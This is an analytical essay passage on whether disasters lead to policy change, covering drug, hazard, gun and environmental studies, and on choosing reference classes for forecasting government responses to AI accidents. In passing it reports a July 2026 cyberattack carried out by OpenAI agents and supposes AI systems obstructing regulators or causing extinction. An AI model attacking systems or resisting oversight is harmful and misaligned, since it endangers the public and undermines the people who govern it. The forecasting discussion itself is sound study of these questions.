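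The deaths may have done more to change what the act required. In 1937 a company could sell a new drug without government approval. Under the 1938 act, manufacturers had to file a New Drug Application, according to a Cato Institute article on drug regulation. The FDA's list of the changes it had sought includes food standards, false therapeutic claims, cosmetics, medical devices, factory inspections and advertising, but not a check on new drugs before sale. This suggests that the elixir deaths led to the requirement. The evidence is not conclusive, because the list ends with "among other items" and an early draft of the bill could have contained something similar.

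In both disasters, Congress already had a proposal to work on, so neither shows what happens after a disaster in a field where nobody has drafted a bill. A researcher who records only whether a law followed within two years would still count both as successes.

### Natural hazards and national policy

Researchers who begin with events instead of laws have found weaker links to policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011 from the EM-DAT disaster database. Most of the events served to establish each country's long-term average. The researchers then divided the country's exposure from 2007 to 2011, the period they tested, by that average. A country with a score of 2 for deaths had lost twice as many people per year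 as usual.

The researchers measured policy change using reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international programme begun in 2005 to reduce disaster risk. Governments graded their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers subtracted each country's average grade for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

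Of the 85 countries, 63 (74%) improved. All 85 had suffered at least one recorded hazard event in the exposure period, so a forecaster could report that 74% of governments improved their policies after natural hazards. But countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe events did not improve more than the others, and most comparisons showed that they improved slightly less. Across different measures of harm and definitions of a normal period, a one-unit rise in the hazard score went with an average change of −0.08 in the policy grade, and only six of the estimates were statistically significant. It therefore seems that most of the improvement would have happened anyway, perhaps because all of these governments had signed up to the same programme and were working through it.

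The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Nohrstedt and colleagues report 63 countries that improved, 6 that stayed the same and 17 that declined, which makes 86. An error of one country would change the 74% by only about a percentage point.

A more serious weakness is that the grades come from officials and no outsider verified them, though Nohrstedt and colleagues did check the two countries with the highest scores, Swaziland and Chile, against published research. Another is that a government might reform its policies after a disaster but still give itself a lower grade, because it had learned how badly prepared it was.

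The timing also makes an effect harder to detect, because the exposure period, 2007 to 2011, is also the period of the first policy grades. If a flood in 2007 led to a reform in 2008, the reform could already have raised the first grade, which would make the measured improvement smaller. Finally, the study compared countries that had worse years than usual with countries that had milder ones, and left out the nine countries with policy data but no recorded events, among them Sweden, Finland and Monaco. This design would have shown no association if every disaster, large or small, had prompted the same improvement.

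### Cities and climate policy

City governments might respond where national governments do not, since their officials are closer to the damage and the people affected. In 2018 and 2019, 549 cities reported 3,604 measures for adapting to climate change, and 47% of these measures dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the city's region. Because this is a share of measures, it doesn't show how often disasters led to a response. A city on a flood plain also suffers more floods and has more reason to build flood defences, regardless of whether a flood struck in the last five years.

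Researchers matched the measures with 673 hazard events. Cities in regions with more frequent disasters took more measures against the same hazards, but this link disappeared after the researchers allowed for city size, time since the last disaster and national conditions such as political stability. More frequent disasters were associated with fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, possibly because cities focused on the hazards they had already faced. Economic losses were associated with more measures against the same hazard in countries with stable politics and merit-based appointments, but death tolls had little effect. The cities reported their own measures. The disaster data describe regions, so a city may be counted as exposed to a flood that never reached it.

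The link may be weaker still for policies that address the cause of a hazard and not only the damage. Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray (2020) compared 15 cases of local policymaking after extreme weather. *Defocusing disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a London School of Economics working paper, reports in its review of earlier research that the 2020 study found scant evidence of proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. When local policy did change, it usually aimed to manage risks and adapt to them. All 15 cases came after an event, so they can show what kind of policy follows extreme weather but not the background rate of policy change.

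Galanis and colleagues offer an explanation for why attention may not become policy. In their model, a disaster affects climate policy in two ways. It makes voters think that future disasters are more likely, which rewards a government that cuts emissions. It also destroys wealth and forces the government to pay for reconstruction, which makes other spending harder to afford. In simplified form, the budget is:

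consumption = normal output − disaster damage − reconstruction − spending on cutting emissions

If normal output is 100, a moderate disaster that destroys 5 and costs 3 to repair leaves 92, and spending 5 on cutting emissions takes about 5% of what remains. A severe disaster that destroys 30 and costs 20 to repair leaves 50, and the same spending takes 10%. If this burden rises faster than voters' concern, a worse disaster produces less climate policy. Galanis and colleagues show that this can happen when damage is high and politicians care little about the distant future, even if voters overreact to the disaster.

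They illustrate the model with the windstorms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to national income. Those same countries had the smallest increases in climate laws passed per year from 1980–1989 to 1991–2010. Luxembourg had the heaviest damage, at 3% of national income, and a 30% rise in concern, but it was the only country without an increase in climate laws.

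Galanis and colleagues describe this evidence as an illustration, not a definitive test. It rests on a few countries and a single year of storms, and a small country with extreme damage, such as Luxembourg, can strongly influence the fitted line. A difference in lawmaking over two decades is also hard to attribute to a storm. The results are still evidence against inferring a policy response from a rise in public concern, because the two moved in opposite directions in this case.

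### Shootings and gun laws

Gun policy allows a closer comparison because shootings are sudden and have clear dates. In *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control* (2017), Steffen Hurka examined 17 rampage shootings in Western Europe. For each shooting, he asked first whether it started a political debate about gun control and then whether the law changed. A debate followed 12 of the 17, or 71%. Earlier European case studies had looked only at shootings that had political consequences, so they could not have included the other five.

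The number of deaths did not determine whether gun law changed. In 2001 a licensed gun owner killed 14 people in the regional parliament of Zug in Switzerland, and the shooting had no direct effect on Swiss gun law. In 2006 a man in Antwerp legally bought a rifle, left the shop and killed a woman and a child. Belgium substantially overhauled its gun laws soon afterwards. Hurka argues that severity, media pressure, parties closely identified with the issue and the timing of elections can all push gun control onto the agenda. Different combinations of these conditions can lead to the same result.

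The 17 cases don't give a background rate because Hurka deliberately studied reactions to shootings, not gun policy in general. He notes that countries also change their gun laws for other reasons, such as a European Union directive, but he thinks they rarely do so without some outside stimulus. If he is right, the background rate is low, and shootings probably caused most of the reforms that soon followed them. Testing this would require a list of gun-law changes in periods without shootings.

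Luca and colleagues compared firearm legislation in periods with and without mass shootings. They studied 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014, each with at least four deaths, excluding gang and drug crime and most family killings. They also collected 20,409 firearm bills introduced by state legislators. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change in other states. For example, if bills rose from 16 to 20 in a state with a shooting and from 16 to 17 elsewhere, the shooting would account for three of the four extra bills. The model also allowed for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year and each state's own trend.

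A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the state by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death was associated with a further increase of about 2.3%. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of all gun deaths, but one death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. The estimate of 125 is imprecise.

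The total number of gun laws, by contrast, rose by about 9%, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. If laws arrive at random, as assumed earlier, a 9% rise would lift the chance of at least one gun law in a year from 92% to 94%. A forecaster would then see a response rate of 94%, although the effect would be only 2 percentage points.

Luca and colleagues found that in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant change in such laws under Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall change in laws that tightened restrictions. A coder who counted every gun law as a response would have recorded looser rules as evidence that governments act to reduce a danger.

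Luca and colleagues had good reason to treat the timing of shootings as close to random. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment predicted a shooting, which the analysis allowed for. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the method produced false effects no more often than expected. The scoring of laws was less reliable. The two people who scored each law agreed only 52% of the time, and only 37% of laws entered the analysis of tightening and loosening. The method also misses any reaction that all states share. If a shooting in Connecticut led legislators in every state to introduce bills, the comparison would count those bills as background and underestimate the effect.

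### Votes after five famous disasters

Kahn studied whether disasters changed how members of the US House of Representatives voted. He chose five because they were famous: the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. His results therefore cannot describe disasters in general. His data covered 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002, of which 15 concerned one of the five disasters and took place soon after it. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had identified the pro-environment side in each vote.

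Kahn compared how the same member voted on bills connected with a disaster and on other environmental bills in the same year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote (the average absence rate was 9.8%), possibly because some opponents of regulation preferred not to be seen voting against it.

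Kahn's explanation is that disasters changed the bills. Sponsors of disaster-related bills took the pro-environment side in 72.7% of their own votes, compared with 56.9% for sponsors of other environmental bills. If committed environmentalists responded to disasters by proposing stricter laws, members could have come to favour regulation more and still voted against more of the proposals. In votes up to 1998, the gap between disaster-related and other bills was 3.3 points, but it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's voting record.

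Votes on nuclear liability avoid part of this problem, because the House considered similar proposals in 1975, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and in 1987, after both. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 moved from supporting higher liability limits to opposing them, and five moved the other way. Overall, these members did not move towards stricter liability after the accidents, although much else had changed in those 12 years.

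The average also combines very different results for individual disasters. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on bills connected with Love Canal than on other environmental bills that year, and 27 points less likely on bills connected with Chernobyl.

Two features of the design could hide an effect. If a disaster made members more concerned about the environment in general, they would also vote differently on the other bills, and the comparison would cancel out part of the change. The League's list also generally leaves out nearly unanimous votes, so the data would show little of the effect of a disaster that produced a consensus. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money to train nuclear inspectors, but the League did not include that vote.

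### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing a law takes a majority, which is probably why Luca and colleagues found a clear effect on bills and an uncertain one on laws. In their data, about 16% of bills became law. If the 2.4 extra bills after a shooting passed at that rate, they would add about 0.4 laws, a rise of 15%. Their estimate of a 9% rise in laws is too imprecise to distinguish a 15% rise from no rise.

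The studies also answer different questions. Luca and colleagues tested whether any mass shooting matters, Nohrstedt and colleagues tested whether worse years matter more than milder ones, and Kahn tested whether a disaster changes votes on its own subject more than votes on other subjects. A forecaster who wants to know what a first serious AI accident would change needs a comparison with no accident, like the one in Luca and colleagues' gun study.

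The type of event may also matter. Many countries have floods or storms every year, and governments may already have decided how much to spend on protection, in which case they learn little from one more flood. A mass shooting or an oil spill can reveal a failure that officials had not considered. Natural disasters also use up money that reforms would need, as Galanis and colleagues assume in their model, whereas a shooting barely affects a state's budget. An AI incident like the July 2026 attack would resemble the shooting in this respect, but one that shut down a country's power grid might not.

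Responses in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If ten governments tighten their rules after an accident and ten loosen them by the same amount, the average change is zero even though all 20 acted. This could partly explain why the policy grades in the Hyogo data moved little on average, but the published results do not show whether it happened there.

### Large effects that an average can hide

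An average effect near zero is also compatible with large effects from a few events. Consider 100 accidents in a field where a law has a 10% chance of passing within two years. Five of the accidents raise the chance to 90%, and the other 95 change nothing. The response rate is:

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%

The five exceptional accidents each had an effect of 80 points, but the average effect across all 100 accidents is only 4 points. A researcher who compared these accidents with 100 similar periods without one would probably not detect this average effect, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points and an estimate of 4 could easily arise by chance. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,000 accidents and 1,000 comparison periods.

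Kahn's five disasters suggest that effects can be this uneven. Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste soon after Love Canal, and the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion on it by 2000. The Toxics Release Inventory followed Bhopal and requires factories to report their emissions. Its division had a budget of $6.6 million in 2004, out of $8.37 billion for the whole agency. Chernobyl had little effect on American nuclear regulation. Kahn attributes Superfund's size partly to the number of abandoned sites, which had no active owner the agency could get to clean them up. With oil companies and factories, regulators could use fines and publicity to change the polluter's behaviour. Superfund's size therefore reflects the problem that Love Canal exposed as well as the political force of the event.

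Some countries' policies improve greatly for reasons other than disasters, and a few of those countries will also have had a recent disaster. The countries that improved most therefore can't show on their own that disasters change policy. In the data of Nohrstedt and colleagues, Chile's average policy grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement, and its economic losses from disasters were 5.5 times their long-term average. Someone who knew only about Chile might credit its disasters. But Japan's grade did not change, even though its losses were 3.4 times their average and included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident. The largest improvement, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected 40% fewer people than usual.

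A claim about exceptional events is therefore useful only if forecasters can identify those events before they know the response. Severity might be one way to identify them. In the gun data, states passed significantly more laws tightening restrictions after shootings that killed ten or more people, under both Democratic and Republican legislatures, but that finding rests on only 11 combinations of state and year. Another sign might be a bill already before the legislature, as the Oil Pollution Act suggests, though one case is not a test. A researcher could record in advance which fields have such a bill, wait for accidents in fields with and without one, and compare each group with periods in which no accident occurred.

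## Which past technologies and hazards AI should be compared with

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, an accident during product testing, and an incident involving a technology that rival states are racing to develop. Suppose a new law follows 5% of cyberattacks, 20% of testing accidents and 10% of incidents involving such technologies (invented figures). All three rates could be accurate, and a forecaster could use any of them as the starting estimate of the chance that a new law follows the next such attack. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

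John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A car insurer following this rule would use the accident rate for young drivers in one city rather than the rate for all drivers. But the rule doesn't help us choose between cyberattacks and testing accidents, because neither class contains the other. Cases that belong to both form a narrower class, but there may be only a handful of them. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 100 cases has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 20 points for an estimate from four cases.

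The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that part of the problem disappears if every probability is relative to a condition. The 5% is then the probability of a law given a cyberattack, and the 20% is the probability given a testing accident. The two don't conflict, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. By that argument, they can't solve it for the first serious AI accident, which is an individual case.

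Where data exist, a forecaster can at least test whether a narrower class is worth using. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between reference classes with tools such as Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of separate rates the forecaster estimates, and L is the probability of the observed results under those rates. A lower score is better, so an extra rate is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score. Suppose a law followed 8 of 40 accidents: 5 of the 10 in industries with few firms and 3 of the 30 in other industries.

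| Classes used | Estimated rates | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 accidents together | 20% | 42.0 |
| Industries with few firms; other industries | 50%, 10% | 37.4 |
| The same, with the first class split into two groups of five | 60%, 40%, 10% | 39.0 |

The forecaster should separate the two kinds of industry but not divide the cases further. The estimate for an accident in an industry with few firms would be 50%.

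### Why forecasters start from past frequencies

The case for using past frequencies comes from research on planning, much of it inspired by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts forecasting from the details of a case (the inside view) with forecasting from how similar cases turned out (the outside view). Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill.

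In one study, students expected to finish their assignments 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students answered "one day before deadline", so they knew the right figure but had not used it in their predictions. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea of predicting from past results into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects comparable finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project within that distribution.

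A student estimating when an assignment will be finished can look at past assignments, which are numerous, similar, and not selected by when they were finished. Comparisons between AI and past disasters usually lack all of these advantages. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover many methods besides reference class forecasting, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other methods were getting undeserved credit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting.

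Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, following a correction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does. A forecaster who picks five disasters that all led to laws, and expects a sixth to do the same, is using an analogy. Kokotajlo doesn't object to analogies, but he wants people to call them that, and he recommends dropping the phrase "outside view". One reviewer thought dropping the phrase was too absolute, since people also misuse the word "truth", and suggested asking what a speaker means instead. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but kept his own recommendation.

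By his standard, most arguments from Three Mile Island or Chernobyl are analogies. The 169 mass shootings in the study of American gun laws form a reference class, but a shooting has little in common with an AI accident. Forecasters often face this trade-off because the hazards with the best records tend to be old and frequent, while AI accidents are new and infrequent.

### Seven candidate classes

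A comparison is more useful if it uses features that could change how governments respond. The table scores seven classes and the July 2026 attack on seven such features. The scores are rough judgements about a typical serious event, and another coder could reasonably change several of them.

| Class | Clear cause | Visible victims | Existing regulator | Ready remedy | Few firms | Rivalry between states | Fast development |
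|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Plane crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful medicines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Financial crises | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pandemics | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
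| Natural hazards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| July 2026 attack | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One way to compare the rows is to give a class one point for each feature that matches the July attack and half a point where only one of the two scores is "partly". Cyberattacks then get 5.5 points out of 7, nuclear accidents 4, financial crises and pandemics 3.5 each, plane crashes 3, and medicines and natural hazards 2.5 each.

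The ranking depends on the kind of AI incident, so no single comparison is best for all AI accidents. If an AI system shut down a power grid and people died, "visible victims" would change to "yes". With the other features unchanged, cyberattacks, financial crises and pandemics would tie at 4.5, followed by nuclear accidents and plane crashes at 4.

Giving each feature equal points also assumes that every feature matters equally, and there is no evidence that they do. Some features probably matter a great deal in particular classes. Aviation regulators act after crashes partly because investigators can usually find the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits exhaustive investigations for a US rate of less than one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. It makes a similar point about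 the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't find the equivalent of a damaged wire, because they don't understand the inner workings of their systems well enough. Instead, developers retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This is a strong objection to expecting an aviation-style technical fix, but a weaker one to expecting a government response, because regulators can restrict a technology before anyone understands the fault. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, long before investigators had finished their work.

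A regulator can order a company to withdraw a harmful drug, and could in principle order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Withdrawal would therefore be a less suitable remedy for an incident with a downloadable model than for a typical drug scandal, even if the harm were the same.

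Cyberattacks match the July attack best on this count, but they vary widely. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom. The company shut its pipeline, drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol, and the White House became involved, although the attackers did no physical damage. Within a month the US Transportation Security Administration had issued binding cybersecurity requirements for pipeline operators. A single rate for "cyberattacks" averages over both kinds of attack, and a forecaster would want to know which kind an AI incident would resemble.

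Natural hazards have by far the longest records, and the weak link between unusually bad years and policy change comes from one of the few studies that count every case, including those where policy didn't change. But that result should count for less in a forecast about AI than its sample size suggests, because a flood has no developer to regulate and governments have dealt with floods for centuries.

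### How much COVID-19 shows

Soares drew on one kind of disaster, pandemics, and one example, COVID-19. He reasoned that if governments couldn't ban gain-of-function research after that pandemic, they would not manage the much harder task of controlling AI after a warning shot. The 2025 supplement repeats the argument and reports that such research continued "largely unfettered" worldwide in August 2025.

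The argument depends on how closely success at one task correlates with success at another. If general competence alone determined success, a government would succeed at every task up to some level of difficulty and fail at every harder one, so a single failure at an easy task would rule out success at a hard one. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that governments are large and varied, and can be competent at one thing while failing at something objectively easier.

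If tasks are that loosely connected, one case is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% probability to each of two views, that governments respond adequately to 10% of disasters or that they do so for 40%. An inadequate response has a 90% chance on the first view and a 60% chance on the second, so observing one favours the first view by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. The forecaster's confidence in the first view should rise from 50% to 60%.

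Other commenters looked for harder tasks at which governments had succeeded. One argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research, since many states had strong reasons to want the bomb. If so, difficulty alone doesn't predict failure. Soares's critics and defenders then disagreed about why non-proliferation had worked. Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, answered that both superpowers wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb and had the leverage to coerce them. Kaj Sotala recalled research in which Anders Sandberg concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples were chemical weapons, which were not very effective in modern war, and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which industry could replace.

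This suggests an eighth feature for the table, the value of what a government would have to restrict. AI looks more valuable, and so harder to restrict, than almost any technology that governments have successfully banned. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version quoted Yudkowsky's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, in which he says that bombs never produced wealth that kept increasing up to an unpredictable point of disaster.

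Another commenter defended Soares by narrowing his claim. According to this commenter, the aftermath of COVID-19 tested whether people in the effective altruism movement could get a government to perform far better than usual, and there might be no second test before AI arrived. The failure was not meant to prove that governments never do anything right. On this reading, a response rate can't refute Soares, because ordinary responses to ordinary disasters would not be enough. But his evidence would also be little help in predicting whether governments will respond in ordinary ways, such as passing a reporting law.

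COVID-19 also fits awkwardly in its class because scientists have not settled its origin. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, mainstream scientific opinion still favours a natural source, while several US agencies, including the CIA, lean towards a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Governments that believed in a natural source had less reason to treat laboratory research as the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a remote chance of a leak should have justified a ban, because a ban would sacrifice so little. That is a good argument about what governments should have done. But the COVID-19 response is a weaker basis for prediction, because the pandemic's cause was disputed, unlike that of the July attack.

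The failure was also less complete than a yes-or-no score suggests. The US Congress dropped $30 billion of pandemic preparedness money from a spending bill, but one commenter found smaller sums that remained. A commenter from the United Kingdom had found officials there easy to influence. According to a note to the supplement, the US government seemed inclined by 2025 to stop funding gain-of-function research, though other countries had not coordinated with it.

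Smaller events had already produced a restriction of the kind Soares wanted. In 2014, the US government imposed a moratorium on some gain-of-function experiments after safety scares involving anthrax, avian influenza and smallpox, as Evans and Muldoon (2021) recount in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These scares did far less harm than COVID-19, but they had an obvious cause inside laboratories. A single success or failure can't establish a rate, but this case shows that using "laboratory accidents" as the comparison class could give a different answer from using "pandemics", even for the same question about the same research.

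### Whether people would blame AI

The LessWrong post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different method. It lists conditions an event must meet and checks possible AI disasters against them, rather than looking for a past case that resembles AI. The event must be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people must attribute it to AI. It must also cause a backlash against further AI development, and advocates must have a suitable policy ready.

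If someone created a pandemic with the help of AI, investigators might not be able to attribute it to AI. Researchers still don't know where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus need not carry any sign that AI helped to design it. The AI developer's records might reveal the misuse, but the company may not have kept them or may prefer to conceal them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

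Even if everyone blamed AI, the backlash might not follow. Doctors would probably use AI to develop treatments, and governments could decide they needed more of it. Similarly, a government that sees AI win battles will want better AI. After a cyberattack that relied on its models, Anthropic argued that the abilities that make such attacks possible also make the models crucial for defence.

The post concludes that there may be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. Its checklist format encourages pessimism, because long lists of requirements multiply down to small numbers. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eight conditions, it would meet all of them with a probability of:

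0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

But the conditions are not independent. A sudden, visceral disaster will also attract investigators, who make attribution more likely. There may also be several disasters. With five separate incidents, each with a 17% chance of meeting every condition, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%. The post also acknowledges that many smaller steps might add up to effective governance without a single decisive shock.

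The past cases don't support treating every condition as essential either. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, and pipeline operators had heard warnings about ransomware for years before the Colonial attack. The table therefore treats the conditions as features that raise or lower the chance of a response.

The July attack easily met the attribution condition, because OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. It only partly met the backlash condition. Officials sued, issued subpoenas and proposed liability for developers, but the White House also created a body whose stated purpose was to keep America in the lead. The attribution condition would be harder to meet for a cyberattack of uncertain origin, such as the one that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. The post reports that nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part in that attack.

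### Nuclear weapons and danger to the powerful

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that the usual comparisons are misleading because the people in power were mostly safe from those hazards. A politician could wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident before acting, and might have preferred not to act even then. An uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, including the politician. Leaders who understood this would treat the danger like a possible war and would not need a disaster to persuade them.

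Krueger therefore prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments recognised what such weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details.

The comparison supports the claim that governments can take a new danger seriously in advance, but it is much weaker evidence that they will show restraint. The United States recognised the potential of nuclear weapons and built them, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Disarmament talks failed, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968. A coder who recorded restraint and acceleration separately would put the first decade firmly under acceleration, as with Sputnik. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asked whether events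 like Hiroshima lead states to start deterrence programmes by default, but did not estimate an answer.

Krueger could reply that a bomb threatens the enemy, while an uncontrolled AI system also threatens its owner. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to build one first. However, they have to believe it, and Krueger's argument is explicitly about what happens if they do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that leaders come to see AI as a threat to their own lives, an 80% chance of strong restrictions if they do, and a 10% chance if they don't. The overall chance is:

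0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

Doubling the chance that leaders are convinced would raise this to 52%. Most of the disagreement between Krueger and Soares could therefore be about persuasion, and the history of disasters is of little use on that question. One reader replied to Krueger that people rarely reason their way to such beliefs and usually need something visceral, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough. Krueger is more optimistic and points out that concern about AI had grown very quickly since the start of 2026, before any catastrophe.

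Nuclear weapons also make a poor reference class in Kokotajlo's sense, because the class has only one member. Biological weapons would be an obvious second member, but with a different result, since many of the same governments renounced them in a 1972 treaty.

### Whether any class is close enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reject the search for a reference class for human extinction. They say that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the resemblance between the process that produced those cases and the one that will produce the new case. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data are used, which is good enough for insurers. Forecasts of geopolitical events are much less certain.

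Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder to compare with past events. They argue that past accidents with mass deaths provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

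This objection is much weaker against a forecast of how governments will respond to an AI accident, because most of the institutions involved have responded to harmful events before, even though the technology is new. Legislators, agencies, courts, companies and voters would all shape the response. The same US Congress that would debate an AI law has debated laws after oil spills, drug scandals and shootings. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own scale, the question belongs near the Greek exit, where past cases give rough guidance.

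Forecasts of government response are also easier to check than forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is identical but never goes below 1%, with 95% reliability. Response rates are far from zero, and forecasts of a response within two years can be scored soon enough to be useful. If one forecaster gives every accident a 10% chance of leading to a law, another gives 30%, and the first is right, the evidence from about 26 accidents would on average favour the first by 20 to 1.

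The objection becomes stronger again as the imagined accident becomes more extreme. A government might depend on the AI system it wanted to restrict, or a system might obstruct the response. No legislature has faced either situation. Past response rates are therefore most useful for accidents like that of July 2026 and least useful for the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument also applies in part to the narrower question. They think governments must be able to justify costly policies to the public, and a response rate that depends on an unexplained choice of reference class would not provide that justification.

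### Using several classes at once

Forecasters can use many reference classes instead of one and state the weight they give each. Freitas-Groff tried this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for two outcomes, human extinction caused by superhuman AI and the share of the world's resources that such AI would control. The document doesn't estimate government responses, but the method could apply to them.

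Freitas-Groff collected six groups of comparisons: newly dominant species, other alleged extinction threats, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, current AI systems, and defective products. Each group contains several measurements, which Freitas-Groff converted to a common period, such as 50 years.

Classes in which the outcome has never happened need special treatment, because a rate of zero would imply that it never could. For inventions that once seemed threatening, Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that estimates the rate as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), where x is the number of extinctions and n is the number of inventions. No extinctions among 20 inventions would give 0.5/21, or 2.4%. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the correction.

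Freitas-Groff then started with equal weights for the measurements, reduced the weight of those that largely repeated each other, and made some exceptions for comparisons that seemed especially good or bad. Dominant species got the most weight, followed by extinction threats. The combined estimate for extinction within 50 years was 3.75% as a weighted arithmetic mean but 0.03% as a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The geometric mean gives small values much more influence. For two equally weighted classes with rates of 10% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.3%.

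The base rate from a single reference class can be just as sensitive to how the class is defined. About half of large-animal species died out after humans arrived, which could serve as the rate at which a more intelligent species destroys others. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The same extinctions give a rate of about 50% for humans alone, 6.25% averaged over the great apes, and 0.11% averaged over the 450 species of primate.

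Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a full list shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who fears extinction from AI, for example, has to rely on comparisons with the fate of other species. A full list therefore has an advantage over an argument from a single case. But the weights given to the classes come from judgement, and Freitas-Groff calls the results rough and invites readers to change them.

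### Choosing a class after seeing its rate

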